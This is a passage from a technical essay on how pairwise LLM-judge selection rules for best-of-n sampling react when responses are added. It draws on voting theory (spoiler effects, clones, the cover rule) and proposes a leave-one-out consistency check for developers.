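Best-of-n sampling often produces near-copies because every response comes from the same model and prompt. Choice theorists have long expected that adding a near-copy of one option can change the odds between the existing options. Suppose commuters are equally happy to take a car or a red bus. Adding a blue bus at the same stop gives them no new reason to prefer buses to cars, so it should take riders mostly from the red bus, lowering the odds that they choose the red bus over the car.

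Votes on the website Chatbot Arena can't show whether a third answer changes the verdict on a pair, because voters there see only two anonymous model answers at a time. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four language-model judges, which made 138,400 choices from sets of two or three answers. Eight models wrote the answers, in response to 200 English prompts from the site. The key comparison used an answer S, an answer T from an unrelated model, and a third answer from either a close relative of S's model, such as another version or size, or an unrelated model of similar strength.

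If the third answer did not affect how a judge weighed S against T, the odds between them would be the same in both cases. With choices pooled over all prompts, the relative raised the log-odds of T over S by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), which means the odds rose by about a tenth.

Pooling can produce such a shift even if no individual verdict depends on the third answer. Suppose a judge picks each answer with a probability proportional to a fixed strength, so that on any given prompt the odds between S and T are the same whichever third answer is included. On half the prompts, S and its relative each have strength 4 and T has strength 1. On the other half, S and its relative each have strength 1 and T has strength 4. An unrelated third answer always has strength 2. When the third answer is the unrelated one, S wins 4/7 of the first half and 1/7 of the second, while T wins 1/7 and 4/7,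 so they tie overall. When the third answer is the relative, S wins 4/9 and 1/6, while T wins 1/9 and 4/6, so T wins 14 times for every 11 wins by S.

The effect within a prompt is the relevant one for best-of-n, and Bakshi and colleagues found a shift there of only 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09. The shift was clear for GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, at 0.12 each, but not for Claude Haiku 5.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. This is much weaker evidence of set-dependence than the image experiment. The test was also less severe, because it compared one plausible third answer with another, whereas Chang and colleagues searched fifty bad images for any that would change the winner.

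### When the other responses should matter

Some questions can't be answered without knowing the whole set. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?*, give the example of picking the median. The median of 2, 5 and 8 is 5, but the median of 2, 5 and 1 is 2, so no fixed preference between 2 and 5 can be right both times. The same goes for picking the one tool in a list whose function no other tool repeats. If the list has two translation tools and one that merges PDF files, the right choice is the PDF tool. If another PDF tool replaces one of the translation tools, the right choice is the remaining translation tool.

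Best-of-n has tasks of this kind too. A system may sample several answers to a mathematics problem and return the one that most of the others match. Another sample that matches B can then rightly change the winner from A to B, so it would be a mistake to apply binary expansion consistency to that choice.

A model shown the whole set won't necessarily use the information. Li and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters on ordinary decision tasks and tested it on new examples of the two set-dependent tasks. Shown all the options, it found the median only 35.7% of the time and the unrepeated tool 10.0% of the time. Replacing a tenth of its training examples with set-dependent ones raised the scores to 81.3% and 99.7%. Both tasks are artificial and the model is small, but the result suggests that a general-purpose listwise judge may have the drawbacks of set-dependence without gaining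 the ability to compare.

The case is harder when quality is the only goal. Suppose two proofs, A and B, look equally sound and the judge slightly prefers A. A third proof, D, then deals with a special case that A overlooks and B covers. A judge that reads all three may notice the gap in A and rightly switch to B, because D revealed that its earlier verdict was wrong. Chang and colleagues accept that a strong new candidate may legitimately change how a judge weighs A against B, so they added only images that the judge considered worse.

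A weak added response could also be informative, since a badly written proof may still include the case that A missed. So a response that loses to both A and B may still be relevant to comparing them. This objection has little force in the image experiment, because nearly all the added images came from other prompts and gave little evidence of how well A or B matched its own prompt. The objection is serious when the responses are written solutions to the same problem.

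If D reveals a requirement that the judge had overlooked, a developer can add it to the judging instructions and compare every pair again, instead of letting D influence individual verdicts. All the verdicts in the new table then follow the same standard, and A may now lose to B directly.

### Setting up the comparisons

Before checking a selection rule for spoilers, a developer should collect each verdict in a separate call containing only the prompt, the instructions and the two responses being compared. If the judge sees all the responses at once, a change of winner could come from either the judge or the rule, and the developer can't tell which.

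Other responses can also affect the verdict indirectly. A judge that compares all the pairs in one long conversation still has the earlier responses in its context. Showing the judge the current standings or a summary of all the responses also gives it information about the others. Criteria can carry the same information if another model writes them after reading all the responses and revises them when a new one arrives, so they should stay fixed as responses are added.

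For some systems, putting several questions into one call may have little effect on the answers. In Jev, adding up to 128 yes/no questions to a call with a two-option question changed the probability of the correct option by less than 0.001 on average. But Rajput and colleagues tested only Jev, whose interface keeps the questions apart. An ordinary chat model that receives several pairs in one prompt doesn't have this separation.

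When a new response is added to a set of eight, the judge needs to compare it only with the existing eight, which takes sixteen calls if each pair appears in both orders. The 28 earlier results stay in the table unchanged. If the judge compared those pairs again, a verdict could change through random variation, and the change could look like an effect of the new response.

Judging each pair in a separate call keeps the other responses from affecting the verdict, but the verdict can still be wrong. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote losing responses to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering without changing their content. This reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences, compared with 9% when the judge scored each response alone.

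## How each selection rule reacts when a response is added

If the judge compares each pair separately and the system stores the verdicts, a new response can shift the win from one earlier response to another only through the selection rule. Most of the rules below always pick the Condorcet winner, the response that beats every other, if there is one. Under those rules, a spoiler can arise only when there is no Condorcet winner. Rules that add up win rates or margins are more vulnerable, because a spoiler can arise even when one response beats all the others.

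### Sequential scan

A sequential scan starts with the first response as the current best. It then compares each later response with the current best and keeps the winner, so n responses take n − 1 comparisons. Srivastava and colleagues used a scan in all their best-of-n experiments with pairwise reward models, on up to 32 responses in shuffled order.

A Condorcet winner always wins a scan because it beats whichever response leads when its turn comes, and then beats every response after it. In a cycle, the winner depends on the order. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If the order is B, C, A, then B beats C but loses to A, so A wins. The last of the three always wins, because the winner of the first match has just beaten one rival and must lose to the other.

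Now suppose D is added, and it beats B but loses to A and C. If D comes right after B, then D beats B, C beats D, and C beats A, so the scan picks C. This happens even though A beats D and the results among A, B and C haven't changed. Without D, B would have eliminated C, the only response that beats A, but D eliminates B first.

If D comes last, it plays only A and loses, so the winner doesn't change. Any response added at the end can change the winner only by beating the old winner, because that is the only match it adds. This no longer holds if the responses are reshuffled, since D could land anywhere and the earlier responses would also change places. In a three-way cycle, reshuffling changes the winner two times out of three even without a new response.

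Srivastava and colleagues' procedure also always shows the judge the current best response first. If the judge favours the first response it reads, the result of comparing A with C can depend on which of them was leading. Adding a response that changes the leader could then reverse that result, as well as change which responses are compared. Asking the judge to compare each pair in both orders prevents this reversal.

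### Knockout

*Reward Reasoning Model* pairs responses at random in each round of its knockout. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (Sandan, Dinh and Niehues, 2025) uses a similar tournament to grade exam answers and translations. The judge marks both answers in a match, and the one with the higher mark advances. If the number of answers is odd, one gets a bye and advances without a match.

A Condorcet winner wins every match and therefore the knockout. If there is no Condorcet winner, the result depends on the draw. In the cycle of A, B and C, the response with the bye wins, because the match between the other two always eliminates the one that would beat it.

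Suppose A had the bye and won, and D then joins and loses to all three. Four responses need no bye, but whichever one is drawn against D is sure to advance. If that is B, then C knocks out A and B beats C in the final, so adding D moves the win from A to B. In a scan, a response that loses to all the others can't change the winner, because it never knocks out another response.

A developer can avoid this by keeping the previous winner and comparing it with the new response, which is the same as adding one step to a scan.

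Repeating the tournament with new draws reduces the role of luck. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, do this to train a model that writes long research answers. They shuffle eight responses, run a knockout, give a point for each win, and repeat the whole tournament up to eight times. The points then become training rewards. (They also tried groups of four with two winners each, but there the judge sees four responses at once, which brings back the problems of listwise judging.)

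Adding a response can change the ranking even when wins are averaged over every possible draw. Response D from the scan example beats only B. Before D joins, there are three possible draws, each giving a different response the bye, and A, B and C win two matches each across them. With D, there are again three possible draws, and across them C wins four matches, A three, and B and D one each. A falls from a tie for first to second place behind C, even though A beats D. In one of the draws, D eliminates B, the only response that beats C.

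### Counting wins

If the judge has compared every pair, the system can pick the response with the most wins, which voting theorists call Copeland's rule. Chang and colleagues describe two earlier systems that work this way. In pairwise ranking prompting, the judge compares each pair in both orders, and each response gets half a win if the two results disagree. In Pref-GRPO, a method for training image generators, the judge compares each pair once, and each image's reward is its share of wins.

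Suppose every match has a winner, A has the most wins, and the new response loses to A. A gains one win and no other earlier response can gain more than one, so none of them can overtake A. The new response can overtake A, but only when there are at least five earlier responses. For example, if five responses have each beaten two of the others, a sixth that beats all of them except A has four wins, while A has three. With fewer than five earlier responses, the new response can at best tie with A.

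Holliday and colleagues prove that counting wins satisfies binary expansion consistency with up to four candidates and an odd number of voters, if all candidates tied for the lead count as winners. They place the first failure at five candidates, which is right if matches can end in ties. For example, four responses that all tie with each other have 1.5 points each. If a fifth response loses to one of them, A, but beats the other three, it has 3 points and A has 2.5, so A no longer wins even though it beat the new response. If every match has a winner, the first failure comes with the sixth response.

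This protection keeps A among the leaders, but a system that returns one response must still pick one of them. Chang and colleagues found that pairwise ranking prompting left several images tied for first in 23.4% of 128 groups of eight images. The method then picks the tied image that came first in the original order.

Breaking ties by margins can bring back spoiler effects, even though it looks more principled. Suppose A beats B by 0.5, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 3. Each has one win, and their total margins are −2.5 for A, 2.5 for B and 0 for C, so B wins. D then joins, losing to A and B but beating C. A and B now have two wins each, while C and D have one. The tie-break now counts only the margin between A and B, so A wins by 0.5. B loses even though it beats D and is still tied for the most wins, because its margin over C no longer counts.

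### Adding up win rates

Counting wins treats a match that ends 6–4 like one that ends 10–0. A system can keep the difference by adding up each response's win rates, which gives the same order as Borda's total of margins when margins are votes for minus votes against. The earlier Borda example had three responses before the spoiler joined, but two are enough:

| Win rate of row | Against A | Against B | Against D | Total before D | Total with D |
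|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.40 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.05 | – | – | 0.45 |

A wins before D joins, and B wins afterwards. There is no cycle, and A beats both of the others.

B overtakes A whenever B's win rate against the newcomer exceeds A's by more than A's existing lead. Here the difference in win rates is 0.35 and the lead is 0.10. This can happen only if B does better than A against the newcomer, which it may do by a wide margin even when the judge slightly prefers A to B. For example, D might make the same kind of argument as B but with an obvious error, while A takes an approach that is harder to compare with either.

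If the added response loses every match, counting wins gives each of the other responses one more win, so their order doesn't change, while summing win rates adds more to the responses that beat it more reliably, which can change their order. For this reason, Chang and colleagues use the count of wins as the reward, though they also calculate a version of the sum from the judge's probabilities during training.

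### Bradley–Terry and Elo ratings

Ratings seem to offer a way to avoid spoiler effects, because they account for each opponent's strength. The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a strength, and a response of strength s beats one of strength t with probability 1/(1 + e^(t − s)). Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most likely.

A Bradley–Terry fit to the table above also changes the winner from A to B. The best-fitting ratings make each response's expected number of wins equal its actual number. If the judge has compared every pair equally often, a higher-rated response always has more expected wins, so the ratings put the responses in the same order as their total win rates.

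The fitted strengths imply that B would beat A 59% of the time, although the judge preferred A 55% of the time. They also imply that A would beat D 74% of the time and B would beat D 81% of the time, while the judge's actual rates were 60% and 95%. One number per response can't reproduce all three results, and the fit reverses the narrow one between A and B. If the judge's results had matched the model exactly, A would have been stronger than B and would also have beaten D more often than B did.

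Elo ratings use a similar formula but usually change after each match, when points move from the loser to the winner. An unexpected win earns more points than an expected one, so the order of the matches can affect the final ratings. To save time, *Reward Reasoning Model* suggests using only a sample of the pairs. The ratings then also depend on which pairs the sample includes.

### The cover rule

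Chang and colleagues' Swap-Pair tries to remove irrelevant responses before it counts anything. A response is covered if some rival beats it and also beats everything it beats. The rule has three steps:

1. Remove all covered responses, and repeat with those that remain until none is covered.
2. Count each survivor's wins against the other survivors, with half a win for a tie.
3. If several survivors have the most wins, add up each one's margins against the others in the tie and pick the highest total. If that is also a tie, pick the one that comes first in the list.

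In the tie-break example, D beats only C. B beats both D and C, so it covers D. The cover rule therefore removes D at the start, and B wins as it did before.

Chang and colleagues adapt a known result about tournaments to prove that adding a covered response cannot change the winner if the margins between the earlier responses stay the same.

First, covering is transitive. If C covers B and B covers D, then C beats everything B beats, including D and everything D beats, so C covers D.

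Second, a covered response stays covered until the rule removes it. Suppose B covers D. Removing a third response can only shorten the list of responses that B has to beat, so B still covers D. If the rule removes B, some other response must have covered B, and that response also covers D. The order of removal therefore doesn't affect which responses remain.

If the added response is covered, we can imagine removing it first. This leaves the original responses with their original margins, and the selection then proceeds as before, because the later steps use only comparisons between the responses that remain.

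Binary expansion consistency protects a winner from newcomers that it beats. The cover rule's guarantee also protects a winner from some newcomers that it loses to. Chang and colleagues give an example with four generated images where A, B and C form a cycle and D beats A. C beats both D and A, so it covers D, and the cover rule picks A with or without D. Counting wins or adding up margins would switch the pick to B when D is added. Binary expansion consistency would allow that switch because A loses to D.

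However, the cover rule doesn't protect a winner from every newcomer it beats. In the earlier cycle, A beats B by 0.5, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 3. The rule picks B on total margins. If a response E joins instead of D, it loses to B by 1, beats A by 3, and beats C.

Only B beats E, and B doesn't beat A, so E isn't covered. But E covers C, because it beats C and also A, the only response C beats. With C gone, A beats B, B beats E, and E beats A. Each has one win, but E wins with a total margin of 2, compared with 0.5 for B and −2.5 for A, even though it lost to B. B remains after the cover step but loses the large margin over C that had put it ahead.

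The rule normally returns one response and treats all responses equally. Under the impossibility theorem, no such rule can fully protect against spoilers, so some failure of this kind is unavoidable.

### Eleven rules on the same results

Chang and colleagues also compared eleven rules on every combination of margins from a fixed grid, including ties and cycles. Each case had three responses and a newcomer, which could take any of four places in the list. The newcomer lost every match in 13,500 of the 36,900 cases, and in the other 23,400 it was covered but won at least one match.

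The middle columns of the table give the share of these cases in which the win moved from one original response to another. The last two columns cover the two Qwen judges in the earlier test with up to fifty worse images, and give the share of image sets in which at least one of those images moved the win to another original image.

| Rule | Newcomer loses every match | Newcomer is covered but wins a match | Real images, 8B judge | Real images, 32B judge |
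|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover rule | 0% | 0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Count of wins, ties broken by margins among the tied | 0% | 12.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Insertion sort | 0% | 12.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Count of wins, ties broken by all margins | 8.4% | 12.6% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Elo on wins | 6.4% | 13.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Merge sort | 12.0% | 18.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Knockout | 18.2% | 21.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Bradley–Terry on win probabilities | 20.3% | 19.6% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
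| Sum of win probabilities | 20.3% | 19.6% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| Elo on win probabilities | 21.4% | 19.9% | 4.8% | 2.3% |
| Sum of margins | 32.8% | 19.6% | 7.6% | 3.3% |

Insertion sort and merge sort are standard ways to order a list by comparing two items at a time. Bradley–Terry and the sum of win probabilities have identical figures, as expected from the argument that they rank responses in the same order.

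The grid figures count constructed cases, so they don't show how often a rule would fail in practice. A knockout fails in 18.2% of the grid cases where the newcomer loses every match, but it never failed on the real images. A knockout can fail this way only when the field has no Condorcet winner, and most real fields have one. In another of Chang and colleagues' experiments, 245 of 256 groups of eight images had one. Rules that add up margins or probabilities can fail without a cycle, which probably explains why their failures stand out on real images too.

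The two grid columns also measure slightly different things. A newcomer that loses every match has lost to the old winner, so any change of winner it causes is a spoiler effect. A covered newcomer may have beaten the old winner, as in the example with four images, in which case binary expansion consistency allows the winner to change.

The real images were an easy test for the cover rule, because nearly all the added images lost every match. The rule failed in one of the 299 sets, where the added image wasn't covered.

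### A fixed order

Holliday and colleagues describe a simple rule that gives up neutrality to meet the impossibility theorem's other conditions. The rule uses a fixed order of all possible responses, from top to bottom, and picks the highest response that no lower one beats.

The lowest response has nothing below it, so at least one response always qualifies. Only one qualifying response can be the highest, so there is always exactly one winner.

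If there is a Condorcet winner, the rule picks it. No response beats it, so it qualifies, and every response above it loses to it, so none of those qualify.

The rule satisfies binary expansion consistency. Suppose it picks A, and a new response D loses to A. A still qualifies, because D doesn't beat it. Each response already above A still loses to something below it, and so does D if it is above A, because it loses to A. The rule therefore still picks A as the highest response that qualifies.

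One can also apply the rule from the bottom up, starting with the lowest response and switching to the next one up whenever no response below beats it. This resembles a scan, except that in a scan a challenger only has to beat the current best.

In the four-response table that illustrated the impossibility theorem, A beats B and D, B beats C, C beats A, and D beats B and C. With A at the bottom, followed by B, C and D, the rule picks A both before and after D is added. Without B, the rule picks C instead of D. If B is then added, C can lose its place because it loses to B.

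Putting each new response at the top makes the rule even more stable. A newcomer then wins only if no earlier response beats it. Otherwise the old winner stays, because a response at the top can't affect whether those below it qualify. Adding a response therefore never switches the winner from one earlier response to another. But a newcomer that beats the current winner still fails to replace it if it loses to any other response.

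The drawback is that the order of the responses determines the winner when the judge's verdicts form a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, the rule picks A when the order from the bottom is A, B, C. With the same verdicts, it picks B when the order is B, C, A, and C when the order is C, A, B.

The response at the top never wins such a cycle, because whatever beats it must be below it. If a developer orders responses by their scores from a pointwise reward model, putting the best-scored response at the top would therefore prevent it from winning any cycle it belongs to. It is better placed at the bottom, where nothing can disqualify it.

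Holliday and colleagues also mention a two-stage rule by Horan and Sprumont that always picks one winner and satisfies even the full version of expansion consistency, but it is not neutral either.

### Near-duplicate responses

Voting theorists call candidates clones if no voter ranks any other candidate between them. A rule is independent of clones if removing a clone never changes whether a member of its group wins or whether any candidate outside the group wins. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues point out in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) that clones are especially easy to create when the candidates are drafts of a text.

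A pairwise judge produces no rankings, so we can call two responses near-clones if they have nearly the same results against every other response. If the rule picks the response with the highest sum of win rates, adding a near-clone counts the other responses' results against the original roughly twice. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time and beats C 70% of the time, while B beats C 78% of the time. A leads B by 1.25 to 1.23. Adding a near-clone of C, the weakest of the three, with the same results against A and B changes the choice to B, which then leads A by 2.01 to 1.95.

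When a rule counts pairwise wins, adding a near-copy of the winning response can make that response lose. Suppose A beats B by 3, B beats C by 2, and C beats A by 1. Each has one win, and A is selected on total margins. Then a near-copy of A is added that gets the same results as A against B and C and loses narrowly to A. A and C now have two wins each, and C is selected because it beats A.

The cover rule handles this case well. A beats both the copy and B, the only response the copy beats, so the rule removes the copy and picks A. If the copy had narrowly beaten A, it would have covered A and the rule would have picked the copy instead, giving the user almost the same text.

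An exact copy is a greater problem. When a judge compares two identical texts in both orders, its preference for the first position cancels out and the margin is zero, so neither text covers the other. C then has two wins, while A and its copy have one and a half each, so C wins. A developer can avoid this by deleting identical texts before the comparisons.

Under the fixed-order rule, a near-copy does no harm if it sits next to the original in the order and has the same pattern of wins and losses against the others. Every other response is then above both or below both in the order, so adding the copy never changes whether that response qualifies. If the copy and the original are far apart in the order, the copy can change which of the others wins. Ordering the responses by reward-model score would usually keep near-copies close together, since they should receive similar scores.

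Neither independence of clones nor binary expansion consistency implies the other. Instant Runoff is independent of clones, but in the simplified Burlington election it fails badly when a candidate who isn't a clone joins. Ranked Pairs (with suitable tie-breaking) and Beat Path are also independent of clones but violate binary expansion consistency.

Independence of clones also doesn't determine which clone should win. Berker and colleagues describe an election with twelve voters in which Instant Runoff picks one of two clones, although nine voters prefer the other. Composition consistency is a stronger requirement, under which a rule must first choose the best group of clones and then the best candidate within it. Instant Runoff, Beat Path and Split Cycle fail this requirement, but Berker and colleagues found that one version of Ranked Pairs and one version of the Uncovered Set meet it.

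Two sampled responses will rarely have exactly the same results against every other response. In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) measures how close two candidates are to being clones by the share of voters who don't rank them next to each other. With four or more candidates, even a tiny share is enough to break the independence-of-clones guarantee for Instant Runoff, Ranked Pairs and Beat Path. However, in data from Scottish local elections, figure-skating competitions and small-group deliberations, Delemazure found that the closer two candidates were to being clones, the less often removing one changed the outcome.

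## Running the check on a finished tournament

A developer can test whether a selection rule broke binary expansion consistency on a particular prompt without sampling new responses. Any response in the finished tournament can serve as the newcomer. The developer removes it, determines which response would have won without it, and treats adding it back as the newcomer's arrival. Holliday and colleagues state the requirement this way for voting, comparing the full election with the same election minus candidate y.

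### The steps

1. Compare every pair of responses, each in a separate call and in both orders, and store the margins.
2. Apply the selection rule to the full table and note the winner, w.
3. Delete the row and column of one losing response, y, and apply the same rule to the rest. Call the winner of this smaller field x. Put y back and repeat with the next losing response.
4. If x is a different response from w and x beat y head-to-head, record a flag. If x differs from w but did not beat y, record a change without a flag.
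5. Report the flags per prompt and per removal.

With eight responses, the judge makes 56 calls in step 1 and none afterwards. Step 3 takes seven recalculations, which take almost no compute. Chang and colleagues replayed a selection procedure on stored margins in the same way, for 384 groups of eight images, without calling the judge again. Only y may change between the two calculations, so the other stored margins stay the same.

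Removing only the losing responses can miss a spoiler that won. In the four-response table behind the impossibility theorem, Minimax picks D. It still picks D when only A or only B is removed. When C is removed it picks A, but A lost to C, so none of these three removals is flagged. Removing D also makes A the winner, and A beat D by 2, so D is a spoiler. Removing the winner, w, as well therefore completes the test. This removal should be counted separately, because removing the winner always changes the winner.

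### A worked example

This is the earlier example in which a tie-break caused trouble, with D's margins filled in. The rule counts wins and breaks ties by the margins among the tied responses.

| Margin of row over column | A | B | C | D | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | +0.5 | −3 | +1 | 2 |
| B | −0.5 | – | +3 | +1 | 2 |
| C | +3 | −3 | – | −1 | 1 |
| D | −1 | −1 | +1 | – | 1 |

A and B tie on two wins, and A wins the tie-break by 0.5. The removals give these results:

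| Removed | New winner | Its margin over the removed response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | C | −3 | Change, no flag |
| C | A | −3 | No change |
| D | B | +1 | Flag |
| A (the winner) | B | −0.5 | No flag |

Without D, B still wins. B beat D, so including D should not make B lose. Without B, A, C and D form a cycle with one win each, and C leads with a total margin of 2. C lost to B, so there was a good reason not to pick C when B was included. Without C, A beats both B and D.

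The prompt therefore has one flag in three removals of losing responses, and one change without a flag.

The margins in the third column are worth keeping because Simple Stable Voting, a simplified version of Stable Voting, uses them to pick a winner. *Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete* uses the same record to analyse this rule. For each candidate, the paper finds who would win without that candidate and by what margin the new winner beats or loses to it, and calls this link a critical edge. Simple Stable Voting picks the new winner on the critical edge with the largest margin, which here is B, because of its win over D.

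The margins also show whether a flagged choice falls under the exception that Holliday and Pacuit accept in "Stable Voting", which is that the chosen response has a rival claim with a larger margin. Minimax's choice of D in the four-response table meets this exception, but the choice of A here doesn't, because A would win without C but lost to C.

### Why some changes don't count

In a three-way cycle, removing the response that the winner beat leaves the winner facing the one it lost to. This changes the winner under any rule that follows the head-to-head result between two responses, so a simpler check that counted every removal that changes the winner would flag every three-way cycle.

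The check flags none of these changes, because the new winner always lost to the removed response. Holliday and Pacuit see no reason, even a provisional one, for a candidate to win just because it would have won without a rival that beats it. They make an exception when A loses to B but a chain of wins, each at least as large as that loss, leads from A back to B. They don't treat such a loss as a defeat. If A would have won without B, Stable Voting counts that in A's favor, but binary expansion consistency doesn't, so the check leaves these cases out.

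### Reporting the results

Brubach, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections*, ran a similar check on 999 Scottish local elections, each filling several seats. They removed each of the 4,006 losing candidates from the stored ballots in turn and recounted. Under Scotland's version of the single transferable vote, 66 removals (1.6%) changed who won a seat, and these occurred in 49 of the elections (4.9%).

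The two rates can even rank voting methods differently. On the same ballots, one version of Borda had spoilers in 165 elections, with 224 spoilers in all. One version of another method, the expanding approvals rule, had them in only 125 elections but had 239 in all. Borda looks worse per election and better per candidate. (Brubach and colleagues count every change in the winners, whether or not the displaced candidate would beat the removed one, so their figures are not rates of flags.)

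For 500 prompts with eight responses each, a developer would report how many prompts had at least one flag, how many of the 3,500 removals of losing responses produced a flag, and how many produced a change without a flag. The share of prompts with a flag tends to rise with the number of responses, because each extra response adds another removal, so results are comparable only between tournaments with the same number of responses per prompt.

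It also helps to record how weak each flagged response was. Under the Scottish method, the candidate with the fewest first-place votes was a spoiler in nine elections. The nearest equivalent among responses is one that lost every comparison, and a developer would find it hard to justify a winner that would change if such a response were removed.

### Knockouts and scans

Knockouts and scans leave most pairs uncompared, so removing a response can create matches the judge never saw. The surest remedy is to compare all the missing pairs before starting the check, which takes 21 more matches for eight responses. The developer can also replay the tournament with each response removed, call the judge only when a missing pair comes up, and store the verdict for reuse.

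The earlier scan example shows how quickly the check runs into missing comparisons. The order was B, D, C, A. D beat B, C beat D, and C beat A, so C won. Without D, the scan starts with B against C, which the judge never compared. B wins, then loses to A in another new match. Deciding whether this is a flag also requires A against D, which is missing too. A beats D, so it is a flag. After these three extra matches, every pair has been compared.

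In a scan, a response that never led played one match and lost it, so removing it leaves every other match unchanged. Only removing a former leader can change the winner, so only those removals need a replay. If the judge's verdicts follow a ranking and the order is random, a scan of eight responses has on average 1.7 former leaders besides the winner.

When a response is removed, the remaining responses must keep their order. In Chang and colleagues' stored results, reordering the same eight images changed the knockout winner in 51.6% of groups. The judge saw each pair in only one order, so its preference for the image shown first caused part of this effect. If the developer reshuffled the responses after each removal, the check would count changes caused by the shuffle as effects of the removal.

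In a knockout, the developer must also decide in advance what to do with a removed response's slot. One option is to leave it empty and let the opponent advance. Removing any of the four first-round losers then can't change the result, because their opponents advanced anyway. This leaves three losing responses to test.

But leaving a slot empty may not match what the system would do with seven responses. In the earlier knockout example, A won among three responses because it had a bye. When D joined, it lost to everyone but gave B an easy first match, and B won. Leaving D's slot empty gives B the bye, so B still wins and the check misses the effect. Redrawing the original three-response bracket gives A the bye again, so A wins and the check detects the effect. The check should therefore use the bracket that the system would use for the smaller field. If that bracket is random, the developer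 can give each response a random number at the start and build every bracket by sorting on those numbers.

With a complete table of pairwise results, a computer can replay all 315 possible brackets for eight responses. This shows how much the winner's success depended on the draw.

### What a flag proves

For some rules, a flag is evidence of a cycle. Suppose the rule always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, and no comparison ends in a tie. Suppose also that the rule picks w from the full field but x when y is removed, and that x beats y.

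The smaller field had no Condorcet winner. If it had one, the rule would have picked it, so it would have to be x. But x also beats y, so x would then beat every other response in the full field, and the rule would have picked x there instead of w.

Since there are no ties, every response in that field lost to at least one other. If you start with any response and keep moving to one that beat the current one, you must eventually return to a response you have already visited, because the field is finite. The path from that response back to itself is a cycle.

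In the worked example, removing D produced the flag, and A, B and C do form a cycle. Such a rule needs at least four responses to produce a flag, three to form the cycle plus y.

The full field has no Condorcet winner either. If it had one, the rule would have picked it, and it would still beat every other response after a losing response was removed, so the winner would not have changed. If the removed response was that winner, x could not have beaten it.

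For rules of this kind, once the judge has found a response that beats all the others, the remaining comparisons can't produce a flag and can be skipped. Chang and colleagues tested a procedure that proposes a leader, compares it with the other responses, and switches to one that beat it if there is one. If no leader beats all the others, the procedure completes the table. This procedure found the same winners as the full one, with an average of 24.3 judge calls per group instead of 56.

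The proof fails if comparisons can tie. Suppose A and B tie, A beats C by 2 and B beats C by 1, and the rule counts wins and breaks ties by total margin. A wins. Then D joins and loses to A by 1 and to B by 5. A and B still have equal wins, but B now wins on total margin, 6 to 3. The check flags D because removing it changes the winner, although the table contains no cycle. Ties like this are common when a system runs the judge in both orders and records a tie if the answers disagree. For the close pairs in Chang and colleagues' main image test, the answers disagreed 45% of the time with the smaller Qwen judge and 29% with the larger one. Adding the log-odds from the two answers avoids nearly all such ties.

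For rules that add up win rates, a flag is not evidence of a cycle, even when there are no ties. In the earlier table of win rates, removing D changes the winner from B to A. Because A had beaten D, the check records a flag, even though A was already the Condorcet winner before D was removed.

If the check raises a flag, the developer should look for a response that beats all the others in the full table. If there is one, a rule that always picks such a response, called the Condorcet winner, would have avoided the problem. If there is none, changing the rule may remove this flag, but by the impossibility theorem, no rule that treats responses equally and returns a single winner can avoid every such failure.

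### What a clean result leaves open

A table can pass the check even if it contains cycles. If A beats B, C and D, and those three form a cycle, A still wins when any one of them is removed. The winner can also be part of a cycle. With just three responses in a cycle, the tie-break alone decides the winner, yet no removal produces a flag. Passing the check therefore doesn't prove that the judge's preferences are consistent.

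The check also removes only one response at a time, so it can miss the combined effect of similar responses. Adding a near-copy of D to the table of win rates, with the same results against A and B, puts B ahead of A by 2.35 to 1.75. Removing either copy still leaves B ahead, by 1.40 to 1.15, so removing the losing responses one by one doesn't change the winner. Removing both copies makes A the winner. Removing B does raise a flag, because A then wins and had beaten B, but this doesn't show that the two copies were the cause. It therefore makes sense to remove similar responses as a group too.

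A larger gap is that the check can't cover responses the model never wrote. In the worked example, A, B and C pass the check on their own, but adding D changes the winner from B to A. If the model had stopped after three responses, the developer would have seen no sign of this. Sampling more responses and adding each one separately to the original field gives a better estimate of how often a new response changes the result. Even many clean results only put an upper limit on the rate. If 300 independent prompts show no flags, the share of similar prompts that would show one is probably below 1%, at 95% confidence.

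The check tests whether the choice is stable, not whether it is correct. A judge that always prefers the longer response ranks the responses by length, so its table has no cycles. Any rule that picks the Condorcet winner then passes the check for every removal, even if the longest response is the worst. A flag doesn't prove that the choice was bad, either. Brubach and colleagues examined the spoilers under the Scottish method and found that removing them never changed whether the winners met three standard tests of proportional representation.

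Chang and colleagues found that the more stable judging method did not always pick better images. When the judge scored each image alone, neither reordering the images nor swapping in a worse one ever changed its pick among the rest. With a single listwise call, reordering changed the pick in 62.5% of groups. Yet the listwise picks were slightly better by another model's quality scores, capturing 47.5% of the possible gain over a random choice, against 43.1% for individual scoring. On a different set of images, rated by people, individual scoring did better, by 31.0% to 27.6%.

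## Telling judge noise from a real spoiler

The leave-one-out check reuses stored verdicts, so its two calculations differ only in the removed response. If a developer instead reruns the whole tournament with fresh judge calls, the winner can change even though the set of responses is the same.

Suppose A and B are close, and the judge prefers A with probability 0.6 in each call. Two runs then pick different winners 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If we add a much worse response, C, before the second run and it loses to both, the winner still switches 48% of the time. Every switch looks like a spoiler effect, even though C has no effect on the contest.

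### How often judges change their verdicts

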